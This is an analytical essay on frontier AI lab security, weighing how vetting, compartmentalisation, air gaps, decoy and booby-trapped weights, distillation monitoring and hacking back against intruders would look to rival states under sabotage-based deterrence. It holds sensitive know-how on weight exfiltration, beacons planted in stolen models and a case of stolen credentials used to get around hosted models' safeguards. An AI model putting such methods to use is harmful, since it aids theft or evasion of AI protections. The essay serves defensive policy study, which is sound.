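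Prosecutors allege that the engineer, a Saudi citizen, was in contact with the Saudi royal family, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). They also say that a member of the Saudi military booked flights out of the United States for the engineer's wife and child. His lawyer replied that the person who booked the flights is a relative by marriage and that the wife left over a visa problem, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) relays from the *Wall Street Journal*. The engineer has pleaded not guilty to the single charge, intercepting oral communications, and Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026) gives 20 January as the trial date. The criminal complaint doesn't explain what he meant to do with any recordings, so it is too early to call this state espionage.

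Vetting might have helped in both cases, but this is far from certain. The SL5 draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. All staff fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances. From the third level up, they must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, which is aimed at the kind of conduct alleged at Google. From the fourth level up, they must give notice of travel, and the company interviews them and people who know them. Checks recur every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. But an employee who is already working for someone else can lie on the form, and a private company has few ways to find out.

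The task force most expects labs to need their government's help with vetting. It calls private vetting "inherently limited" and suggests that labs may need classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information or new legal powers. Labs have no good substitute for the government's files on foreign spies, though there are commercial substitutes for some government equipment that private companies can't buy freely, such as the strongest class of network encryption device.

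Several proposals would involve the government in vetting lab staff. *AI Security Priorities* calls for vetting adapted to staff with access to sensitive AI capabilities. It lists this with government sharing of classified threat intelligence, under cooperation between the public and private sectors, but doesn't include vetting among its ten most important areas. Nevo goes further and wants CISA to design the screening with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the Pentagon body that handles government background checks.

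Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that a presidential memorandum from June 2026 already directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which may include help with vetting. Government vetting is appealing partly because California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, gives job candidates the right to see certain background reports that an outside firm has prepared on them. That rule makes it hard for a lab to run a secret check for foreign influence, but the government could keep the sensitive findings and tell the lab only whether it recommends granting access.

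A spy agency could also use a vetting file to gather intelligence. The file may list an employee's relatives abroad, foreign contacts, travel and debts. A counterintelligence officer needs these facts to judge whether the employee is open to pressure. A recruiter at the same agency could use them to look for sources in the rival country, perhaps by approaching the employee's former colleagues there. There is no public evidence that anyone has used a lab's files this way. Still, vetting routinely produces more information about people with ties to a rival than any other measure described here, and the rival's intelligence service would surely consider the possibility that it is being used for recruitment.

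Screening by nationality is easier to see from abroad. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no way to screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and shut out its own foreign employees. The department lifted the order on 30 June. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, suggested that the order might be only the start of treating AI development as a security matter. Individual cases are visible too. In October the US Department of Justice announced the OpenAI arrest under the headline *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

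A ban on foreign staff would also hurt the labs. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Thiergart thinks labs can't replace their many non-citizen engineers and American security clearances take too long for the industry. She also rejects the usual government practice of giving each employee only a small part of the information, because it would slow research too much.

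Just Security prefers checks based on a person's contacts and conduct. American export rules for military technology already let some companies use such checks instead of excluding people for their nationality alone. These companies can ask whether an employee travels regularly to certain countries, has business there or stays in touch with their governments. Few people would go through the most thorough checks, mainly those who could copy the weights or disable a model's safeguards. Nationality would still matter, because the same export rules include a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals.

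Foreign governments would probably find checks on contacts less insulting than a ban on their citizens. But these checks require the lab, or an agency helping it, to learn much more about employees' lives and connections abroad.

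## Can a purely protective measure still alarm a rival?

Most inward measures pass Jervis's test for a purely defensive weapon, because they keep intruders out and give the lab no way into anyone else's systems. The test relies on the assumption that what is being protected is harmless, which is usually fair for a fort protecting land and people. But if a rival expects a lab's project to lead to the rival's defeat, it has reason to object to the security measures protecting that project.

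### A standoff that depends on sabotage

The best-known version of this objection comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name plays on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Under MAIM, each side stands to lose its AI project. The argument runs like this:

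1. Superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could let one state dominate all the others. If that state lost control of it, everyone would be in danger.
2. No major power would therefore sit still while a rival built superintelligence alone.
3. Each power can stop the other's project. It can start with spying and covert tampering, then move up to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally a wider conflict.
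4. Each power knows this, so it holds back from an all-out bid for superintelligence.
5. A state that fortified its project well enough would no longer have to hold back.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare fortifying huge data centres to missile defence. If one superpower could have shot down most incoming missiles, it might have struck first and survived the retaliation. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such defences, at first to two sites each, deliberately keeping themselves vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues think fortifying data centres would be extremely expensive, but that even rumours of it could frighten a rival, so they propose formal understandings not to try.

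The paper also warns that security strong enough to keep out a superpower would "heighten MAIM escalation risks". This warning mainly concerns a lab that removes its foreign staff and isolates the rest, not all security measures. The paper also discusses the risk of rogue actors getting hold of dangerous AI, which labs can hardly prevent without decent security.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) treat fortification as evidence of motive. They write that if a state hardens its project while ignoring demands for transparency and smaller acts of sabotage, others will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". That follows only if belligerent states are much more likely to behave this way than peaceful ones. Even a peaceful owner has reason to secure a lab with something worth stealing, and more reason once someone has sabotaged it. Refusing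 to talk seems to be better evidence of hostility than the fortification.

### Is a fortified lab like a missile shield?

The ABM comparison is a loose one. Hendrycks and Khoja explain that MAD works through retaliation, while MAIM works through preemption, stopping a project before it is finished. They liken MAIM to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. On that account, a fortified lab has more in common with a buried enrichment plant than with a missile shield. Iran built its Fordow plant inside a mountain, which added to foreign suspicions, and the United States bombed it in June 2025. But Iran had also kept the plant secret until 2009, so it's hard to say how much of the suspicion was due to its location.

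Cold War arms control also encouraged some kinds of protection. *The Manhattan Trap* cites a 1990 joint American and Soviet statement that gave priority to "highly survivable systems", meaning nuclear forces that a first strike could not reliably destroy. Missiles hidden on submarines made both sides calmer because neither could gain much by attacking first, whereas a missile shield threatened to raise tensions by making a first strike more worthwhile.

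Hardening an AI lab could be stabilizing or alarming, depending on what its AI can do. If the AI only helps its country keep up with others, protecting it makes a first strike less tempting. If the AI could disable a rival's nuclear forces, protecting it until it is finished looks much more like building a shield against retaliation.

Specialists do not all agree that a more resilient lab is more alarming to a rival, and some strategists at RAND think resilience can promote stability. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient in order to deter conflict. They draw on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry, and say their strategy aims neither to win the AI race nor to slow it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience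 with mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

### When a rival can't see inside

Secrecy can also alarm a rival, even one with no plans for sabotage. Measures that protect research ideas hide the most, because ideas are much harder to contain than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier study of weight theft to what it calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Stolen weights provide one ready-to-use model, whereas an insight can improve every later model.

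The RAND team consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways an insight could leak. It then defined five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), using the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. Each level adds to the one below and to the measures that already protect the weights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical additions |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Private AI systems for internal tests, intrusion detection |
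| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments with codewords, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | Most standard operations of leading cyber powers | Air-gapped networks, reviews of publications and social media, strict rules on foreign travel |
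| ISL5 | Most top-priority operations of the strongest cyber powers | Isolated facilities, no remote work, no staff shared between top compartments, living quarters on site |

The central idea is compartmentalisation, which divides research into sealed parts so that few people know the whole. It begins informally at ISL2. By ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, and a spy who got a job at the lab should learn about only one area.

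Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deal with theft and don't discuss how these security measures would look from abroad. But the experts worried most about people, including staff who reveal information in casual conversation or at conferences. A foreign government can use the same channels to judge roughly how far a lab has progressed, and it would lose many of those channels if the lab adopted security at ISL4 or above.

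The canary trap, an ISL4 measure in which a lab plants false information to trace leaks, could mislead a rival. A spy who picked up the false information might report a breakthrough that never happened, and the government receiving the report would have few ways to check it.

A large project would still be visible from outside. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to superintelligence would be nearly impossible to hide, because other states could watch its construction sites, electricity use and supply chains. A rival may therefore see that the lab is making an enormous effort but be unable to tell how close it is to succeeding.

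The paper models the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In its illustrative numbers, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the probability, in one state's eyes, that its rival is holding back. Holding back is then worth 10*p*, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). So the state should hold back if:

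10*p* > 1 + *p*, or *p* > 1/9

With these numbers, a state needs very little trust to hold back, so secrecy would do harm only if it destroyed almost all of that trust. But this assumes that winning alone brings little benefit. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a winner would face a serious risk of war or of losing control of its AI. If a government ignored those risks and valued a solo win at 9 instead of 2, it would hold back only if *p* were above 1/2. Less secrecy is therefore enough to push a government into racing when it thinks it could gain more by winning.

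There is little direct evidence about how governments would react to this kind of secrecy. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that deep uncertainty about AI could make states cautious, but could also "fuel worst-case thinking, assumptions of hostile intent" and preemptive risk-taking. Hendrycks and Khoja more confidently expect an opaque, heavily hardened race to cause panic.

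Openness could sometimes alarm a rival more than secrecy would. If a lab were a few months from a decisive breakthrough, showing a rival its progress would do little to calm the rival. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative American strategy of deliberately keeping China unsure how advanced American AI is and where to strike. They call it risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination. Secrecy is most likely to cause needless alarm if the lab is less advanced than its rival fears.

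### Stopping thieves and surviving sabotage

The case for staying vulnerable mostly concerns sabotage, but most lab security is meant to prevent theft. The table sorts the main inward measures by which of these they prevent, and adds two that mainly address sabotage. The sorting is inferred from how each measure works.

| Measure | Does it stop theft? | Does it help against sabotage? |
|---|---|---|
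| Outbound data limits | Yes, for weights | No |
| Confidential computing | Yes, for weights | Partly. It blocks unapproved software, but a chip that erases its secrets also stops work |
| Two-person access | Yes, against a lone insider | Yes, against a lone insider |
| Staff vetting | Partly | Partly |
| Supplier checks | Yes, against hidden backdoors | Yes, against rigged parts |
| Air gap | Yes, against most remote thieves | Yes, against most remote attacks, but not power cuts or missiles |
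| Guarded rooms | Yes | Yes, against intruders, but not missiles |
| Compartments | Yes, especially for ideas | Partly, by limiting what one insider can reach |
| Backup copies, spare sites and reserve power | No. Extra copies give thieves more targets | Yes |
| Underground data centres | Very little | Yes, even against some missiles |

Most of the measures guard against both spying and sabotage, so a lab can't easily promise to stop spies but let saboteurs in. Nevo, for instance, wants a single national programme to protect AI systems from theft, malicious modification and sabotage. Companies also build in some resilience for ordinary business reasons. IAPS's *AI Integrity*, a think-tank report on tampering with AI systems, notes that market forces already push companies to keep their systems running, so a rival should infer little from a measure such as a spare generator.

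Protection against theft can make a project easier to destroy. The SL5 design protects weights from thieves by keeping them in single-building enclaves, but *The Manhattan Trap* warns that extreme centralisation leaves a project more exposed to a single military attack. A government that relied on MAIM might find this reassuring. But an air-gapped, well-guarded lab also closes off quieter forms of sabotage. A rival that could once have bribed an engineer to slow the project may have to choose between a missile strike and doing nothing. This seems to be the best argument that good security could make escalation more likely, and it applies even if nobody misreads the lab's motives.

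Supporters of MAIM may have another reason to care about theft. A reader defending the paper in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay says that stealing weights is arguably a way to maim a project, because it narrows the capability gap between states. On this view, even a limit on outbound data removes one of the rival's options. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' development or stealing their best models.

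Labs still have reason to make their weights hard to steal, because weak security would probably make the race faster and more crowded, even if it made a rival less desperate. Theft could let a rival catch up, and *The Manhattan Trap* points out that a very close race would leave no safety buffer, the spare time a leader might use to make its AI safe. A lab that expects someone to copy its next model within weeks gains little by pausing to test it. Criminals may also get the stolen weights, and a standoff between governments would not restrain them.

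### Would the threat of sabotage restrain anyone?

Protective security takes little away from a rival if sabotage wouldn't work anyway, and several critics doubt that it would. MIRI's essay makes arguments that Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to David Abecassis. Its main complaint is that MAIM lacks clear red lines (the steps in AI development that would trigger an attack) that a rival could monitor, but it also argues that attacks would delay a project without stopping it. A developer whose training run went wrong could go back to the last good version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have hit. In war games about superintelligence, American and Chinese players have often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides carried on more slowly, though MIRI admits that the sample is small.

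Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question the incentive to halt a project under threat of attack. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that halts its project loses essentially what it would lose in an attack, the project itself. A determined government might therefore carry on and hope that the attack fails. Rehman and colleagues also worry that states could attack too early because of poor intelligence about a rival's progress.

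Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with MAD and find that it lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence work. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and nobody knows which step should trigger a response. A rival may not even be able to see that step. Attacking could also be very dangerous, because the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might decide that American dominance is a smaller risk than nuclear war.

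Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't have to stop every project to be useful. The threat would still make a racing state spend money on protection, and could steer it away from the most dangerous methods. They also argue that deterrence can work without precise red lines, as it seems to have done for cyberattacks on the American power grid. They think poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

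The last point is fair, but the reply about delay weakens the ABM comparison. A state that really feared permanent domination would want more than a few months' delay. If sabotage can only cause delay, a fortified lab deprives a rival of something less valuable than the comparison implies. A rival may still overestimate sabotage, as European leaders before 1914 overestimated the power of attack, and it would act on that belief.

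Hendrycks and Khoja name one red line, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. The SL5 draft is meant partly for labs close to this point. So, according to this theory, a rival has most reason to attack the labs that most need the strongest protection. The task force's target of 2028 or 2029 could make things worse, because a rival that believed the theory might want to act before the protections were in place.

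### Which walls alarm whom?

A government that sees AI as an ordinary commercial technology has little reason to fear any of these measures. It may resent a ban on its citizens, but it would probably view an air gap much as it views a drug company's locked laboratories. Wildeford and Delaney note that most of the world still regards training AI as normal and bombing data centres as unacceptable. No government seems to have publicly objected to a lab's security because it protected the lab too well.

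A close competitor that thinks superintelligence would be decisive is likely to worry most about compartments and air gaps, because they hide how far ahead the lab is. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States when they wrote. A country that close can hope to catch up through its own research, so limits on outbound data should trouble it less. If it also believes it could stop the lab by sabotage, it has reason to fear underground data centres and widely spread backup sites, even though they do little to prevent theft.

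A country far behind in AI has more to lose from protections against theft. Without strong labs of its own, copying weights may be its only way to keep up, so even a limit on outbound data or a chip that guards its memory could look threatening. It would largely fear losing the chance to steal, which few other governments would accept as a grievance. Allies could be alarmed too. Hendrycks and Khoja expect them to worry that a lab could lose control of an AI that designs its own successors, and secrecy would prevent them from checking how well the lab was managing that risk.

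A lab can get much of the protection without the most alarming measures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an organisation that protects its weights at the fourth level and its insights only at the second. It would be well defended against weight theft, and its researchers could still travel, publish and talk to colleagues abroad. It would lose more ideas to spies, but foreign governments would see its progress more clearly.

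## How far can a lab hunt for attackers before it looks like spying?

Threat hunting usually means that a lab's security staff search their own network for intruders who have not set off any alarm. They start from a guess, for example that someone is using a stolen login at night, and look through months of records for traces. Threat hunting often appears on lists of offensive-looking measures because the name suggests pursuing attackers into other people's systems, but in this usual sense it is one of the most inward-looking things a lab can do. All the records belong to the lab, so the search harms a rival only if that rival has an intruder in the network.

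Companies and armed forces also use the word for activities that reach much further. No published list seems to sort them by whose system they touch, but most are easy to place:

| Activity | Whose system it touches | What it can reveal about a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the lab's own logs | The lab's | The tools and habits of any intruders it has sent |
| Decoy files and false weights | The lab's, unless the file runs code after a theft | What its intruders are looking for |
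| Watching customer accounts | The lab's, though the customers wrote the text | The plans and working methods of state employees who use the model |
| Receiving classified threat intelligence | None, though an agency may have broken into something to get it | Whatever the agency passes on |
| Scanning the public internet | Everyone's, but only the parts that answer any caller | Which servers resemble a known attacker's |
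| Military "hunt forward" teams | Another country's, by invitation | The malware it has placed there |

### Decoys and booby-trapped weights

A decoy is a file, login or server that no honest employee has a reason to touch. Anyone who uses it is probably an intruder, so an alarm on a decoy is more reliable than one that goes off whenever traffic looks odd.

In 1987 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer looking after computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, exposed part of a Soviet spying operation without planting anything outside his own laboratory. He was following a hacker who never stayed connected long enough for a trace, so he filled a directory with official-looking papers about an invented missile-defence network. The hacker stayed to read them, and investigators traced the call to Hanover in West Germany. The hacker had been selling what he found to the KGB. A stranger in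 Pittsburgh later wrote to the laboratory asking for the same papers, so someone had evidently passed the hacker's findings along.

An AI lab could do the same with false weights, files of the right size that hold a useless model. These would work well alongside a limit on outbound data. If a lab stores nine false files with a real one-terabyte file and a thief can't tell them apart, the thief has to copy 5.5 files on average to get the real one. At 1 megabit per second, that takes about 510 days instead of 93. A thief who can see which file the lab's servers load would skip the decoys, so the lab would have to load the decoys sometimes too. No frontier lab seems to have said that it uses false weights, but a lab that did use them would have good reason to keep it secret.

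A booby trap goes further, because it does something after the theft. In the mildest version, the lab trains a model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, so that it can recognise a stolen copy if someone offers it to the public. A beacon, which is more intrusive, is code that sends the lab the address of any computer that opens the file. Some older formats for storing weights can run code on loading, which is partly why many developers have moved to a format that can't. A careful thief would defeat the beacon by opening the file on a machine with no internet connection. The most aggressive trap would damage the thief's computer, or hide a flaw in the model that shows up only after the thief has built something on it.

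If spies steal a file containing a beacon, the beacon runs the lab's code on someone else's computer. Investigators in the rival state would find a program reporting to an American server, just as they would after an American break-in. Learning that their own spies had brought it in would do little to reassure them. A lab that wants to look purely protective should use decoys that only raise an alarm inside its own network.

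### Watching for customers who copy the model

A lab can also watch customer accounts for distillation (copying a model by training on its answers), which American agencies accuse six Chinese firms of doing. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of those exchanges.

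The fraudulent accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might also reach, so the lab has to compare accounts to find groups that behave alike. The copiers bought access through commercial middlemen, one of whom ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests. When Anthropic closed accounts, others replaced them within hours. Anthropic uses software that classifies traffic and recognises patterns of behaviour, and it has tightened identity checks on the routes that the fraudulent accounts used most. It is also working on ways to make its answers less useful for training other models.

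All of this happens on Anthropic's own servers, but it also showed the company what its competitors were trying to improve. DeepSeek targeted reasoning and used Claude to grade its own model's answers during training. Moonshot targeted reasoning and tool use for AI agents, and MiniMax targeted coding and tool use. A company would normally have to pay for market research, or spy, to learn this about its rivals.

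The Chinese firms could see their accounts close and later read the accusation. They could also read Just Security's proposal that Washington put the three firms on its export blacklist, then restrict their access to American cloud computing, and finally freeze them out of the American financial system if they carry on. So the monitoring itself harms nobody abroad, but the evidence it produces can be used to justify sanctions.

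### Why a report on foreign operators resembles intelligence work

Labs also look for customers who work for foreign governments, and they publish some of what they find. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding tool to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers two propaganda campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian.

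The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who employed them. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators also used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and that some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. OpenAI banned the accounts.

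The Russian case looks most like intelligence work because OpenAI obtained the operators' internal reports. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write these reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them using it to produce propaganda. Huo (2026) notes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the reports exposed campaigns nobody had previously tied to Russia. OpenAI found the reports on its own servers, whereas spy agencies break into foreign networks to get such material.

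Other users, probably Chinese, have been similarly careless. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes how they used ChatGPT to edit work reports and to help design systems for monitoring social media. OpenAI could therefore see part of a surveillance system before anyone had built it.

The investigators sometimes look beyond their own records. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), an inquiry into some AI-written posts led to a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, whose website OpenAI's models had not written. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 articles on the site and found that 34 were copied, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. In another Russian case, described in OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), the company identified the operators' attempts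 to use other companies' AI tools. None of this required a break-in, since anyone can read a public website. But an intelligence analyst would work in much the same way, collecting traces, linking them, naming a likely sponsor and judging how well the operation worked.

OpenAI told the authorities about both cases in its October report. It also views the work politically. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) says the company's mission requires disrupting attempts by "authoritarian regimes and their proxies" to misuse AI, so an official in Beijing could fairly conclude that OpenAI has taken a side.

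There are good reasons not to call this spying. OpenAI does not offer its service in Russia, and the operators disguised their location to get in. A company that finds such customers on its own servers hasn't intruded on anyone. OpenAI also published what it knew, which shows the operators how they were detected, whereas a spy agency would usually keep quiet and go on reading. It was cautious about naming suspects, and reported only signs of a link with a Russian organisation called Politology. The accused can also respond, as the Burke Institute did when it rejected the charge that it wasn't a legitimate think tank, according to Fortune (2026).

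A company's report can affect relations between governments. In February 2013 the American security firm Mandiant accused a unit of the Chinese army of stealing data from at least 141 organisations. Fifteen months later the United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking, and China suspended a joint working group on cyber issues. The indictment probably did more to cause the suspension than Mandiant's report did, but a lab that names a foreign unit can't control what its own government does next.

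### Information from other labs and from spy agencies

Labs exchange much of what they learn about attackers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs a voluntary agreement between Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Meserole (2026), the forum's director, described the agreement to Congress in June 2026 in *The AI Security Landscape*. He said that many developers also have their own voluntary channels to the government, and he asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allow companies to tell one another.

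*AI Security Priorities* ranks sharing of this kind second in importance, after a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI. It also calls for the government to share classified tips, which is more delicate. A lab that receives a tip acts only on its own network, for instance by blocking an address. But the agency may have learned the address by breaking into the rival's systems, and the rival may work this out. If a lab blocks a server that the rival has never used before, the rival has reason to suspect that someone is reading its plans, even though the lab itself has done no spying.

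Companies that share data with the American government also depend on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects them from certain lawsuits over what they share but keeps expiring. In early November 2026, 35 industry groups asked Congress to extend that protection, which was due to lapse in December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*).

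### Scans and invited soldiers

Scanning the internet means sending probes to a very large number of addresses and recording which ones reply. There are about 3.7 billion public addresses of the older, most widely used type. A single computer with a fast connection can send 1.4 million probes a second, enough to try them all in about 45 minutes. Security companies do this constantly and sell the results. If an attacker's server has an unusual setup, a lab can search those results for similar servers and may find some that the attacker has prepared but not yet used.

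A rival can easily see a scan, because every machine that receives a probe can record it. The rival learns little from the record, since criminals, researchers and governments all scan the same addresses every day. A lab that bought the data from a commercial scanning company would attract no attention. The scan becomes an intrusion if the person running it tries a password or exploits a flaw to see what is inside the machine.

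Since 2018 US Cyber Command, the American military's hacking force, has run "hunt forward" operations, in which it sends teams to search for malware on the networks of foreign countries that ask for help. The team shares what it finds with the host country and brings the findings back to the US. The command often publishes malware samples so that others can block them. One team worked in Ukraine from December 2021 until shortly before the Russian invasion. The command counted 22 such missions in 17 countries in 2023, and more than 90 published samples.

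This differs from a break-in because the host consents, and the rival owns the malware but none of the machines. Still, the rival sees foreign military hackers in a neighbouring country taking apart the rival's malware, sent by a force that also attacks networks. The hackers could leave something behind, or learn the host's network well enough to return uninvited. The Cato Institute warned early on that even limited offensive action under the policy of "defending forward" could be misread and lead to accidental escalation. That warning is more about entering a rival's networks than accepting an ally's invitation, but a nervous rival may not distinguish between the two.

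No lab could send such a team, and there is no sign that one has ever hunted for attackers on a lab's behalf. That could happen if a lab had a large data centre abroad and the host government asked for help protecting it, in which case the lab's security would include foreign soldiers.

### One incident, followed outward

An invented case shows where hunting changes character. Suppose that a foreign intelligence service has broken into an American lab.

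1. **An odd log entry.** One night a server that assembles the lab's software contacts an internet address that no machine there has used before. The lab learns almost nothing, because a new update could cause the same entry. The rival sees only that its connection works.

2. **A hunt.** Two analysts search six months of logs. They find the same address on three other machines, each time just after a particular contractor's login, and then a hidden program that lists the files near the model weights. The lab now knows the intruder's tool, working hours and likely aim. The rival notices nothing until the analysts remove the program. Then it knows that the lab has caught it.

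3. **Shared indicators.** The lab sends the address and a digital fingerprint of the program to other labs and to the government. Such clues are called indicators. Two labs find the same program, so the lab learns that someone is targeting the whole industry. The rival sees its tool stop working in several places within a day or two. It can infer that the labs cooperate, and may guess that the government is helping them.

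4. **A request to the hosting firm.** The address belongs to a rented server in the Netherlands, and the lab asks the hosting firm to look into it. The customer turns out to be a furniture shop whose machine the intruders had hijacked. With the shop's permission, the firm gives the lab a copy of the disk, which holds files from other victims and the name of the website that gives the intruders' programs their orders. The rival may see the server go offline. If it discovers that the lab has the files, it can't tell whether the lab got them by asking or by breaking in.

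5. **A court-ordered seizure.** An American company manages the website's name. The lab sues the unknown intruders in a federal court, and the judge orders the company to point the name at a computer that the lab controls. Infected machines all over the world now report to the lab instead of the rival. The lab gets a list of them, which amounts to a partial map of where the rival has been spying. The rival loses control of those machines, but it can read the court papers once the judge unseals them.

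6. **Entering the attacker's server.** The infected machines had also been sending stolen files to a server in the rival's own country, and the hidden program contains its password. By logging in, the analysts could learn whether the weights had arrived, and perhaps delete them. They would probably also see files from operations that have nothing to do with the lab. The rival would see an unknown visitor with a valid password, and would have to guess whether the visitor had come to read, to destroy or to leave something behind.

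The confusion at the fourth step has happened before. In 2018 the journalist David Sanger wrote that Mandiant, while preparing its report on the Chinese army, had gained access to the hackers' own laptops and switched on their cameras. Mandiant denied ever hacking back and said its recordings of the hackers at work came from monitoring that the victims had agreed to. If an experienced American reporter could get the wrong impression, a foreign intelligence service could too.

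Court-ordered seizures are fairly common. By April 2022 Microsoft had used them to take over more than 100 website names from a hacking group that belongs to Russian military intelligence, and it had also seized sites from a group based in China. In December 2024 it sued people who had used stolen credentials to get around the safeguards on AI models it hosts. A judge let Microsoft seize a website central to the scheme, and in February 2025 the company named four suspects, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Such a seizure is an outward measure because it acts on the attacker's property, but a judge has approved it and anyone can check what the company asked for.

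Google may have gone beyond its own network to hunt for attackers. After Chinese hackers broke in, its engineers got into a computer in Taiwan that they suspected was the source, the *New York Times* reported in January 2010. There they saw signs of attacks on at least 33 other companies. The evidence helped show how large the campaign was, but the engineers got it by entering a machine in a third country. No prosecution seems to have followed.

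### What American law lets a company do

The first five steps are legal in the United States if the lab handles them properly. The sixth is normally a crime. The main anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids anyone to access a computer intentionally without authorisation, and it covers many computers abroad. It exempts lawfully authorised investigations and intelligence work by government agencies, but has no exception for self-defence or recovering stolen property.

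The 2015 information-sharing law sets a similar limit. It lets a company monitor and run defensive measures on its own systems, and on those of others who agree in writing. It excludes any measure that gains unauthorised access to, or substantially harms, a system whose owner has not consented. A beacon hidden in false weights is close to this limit, and its legality remains unclear.

The law firm Cooley's briefing *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) notes that most countries have their own laws against hacking and that American permission gives no immunity from them. In the invented case, a lab's analyst who logged in to the server could face charges in the rival state even if Washington had approved the login.

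A bill introduced in Congress in 2017 and again in 2019 would have given companies more freedom to pursue attackers, but it never passed. It would have protected companies that used beacons to identify thieves. It would also have let victims who had notified the FBI enter an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or interrupt the attack.

### The August 2026 memorandum

The Trump administration's national cyber strategy of March 2026 promised to "unleash the private sector" against hostile networks, according to Paul, Weiss' *White House Establishes Program*. Soon afterwards the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said he was not talking about companies "engaging in a cyber offensive campaign", CyberScoop reported. On 12 August the president signed a memorandum that set up something close to such a campaign.

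The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) lets vetted American companies, under government control, break into the computers of foreign criminal groups to secretly collect information or to cause disruption and destruction. One official from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security must coordinate on every operation, and no company may act without written approval. The officials may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to count as a use of force under international law. A company that exceeds its orders, for instance by hitting a computer in the United States, must stop immediately and report it. The departments may also require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks its contract.

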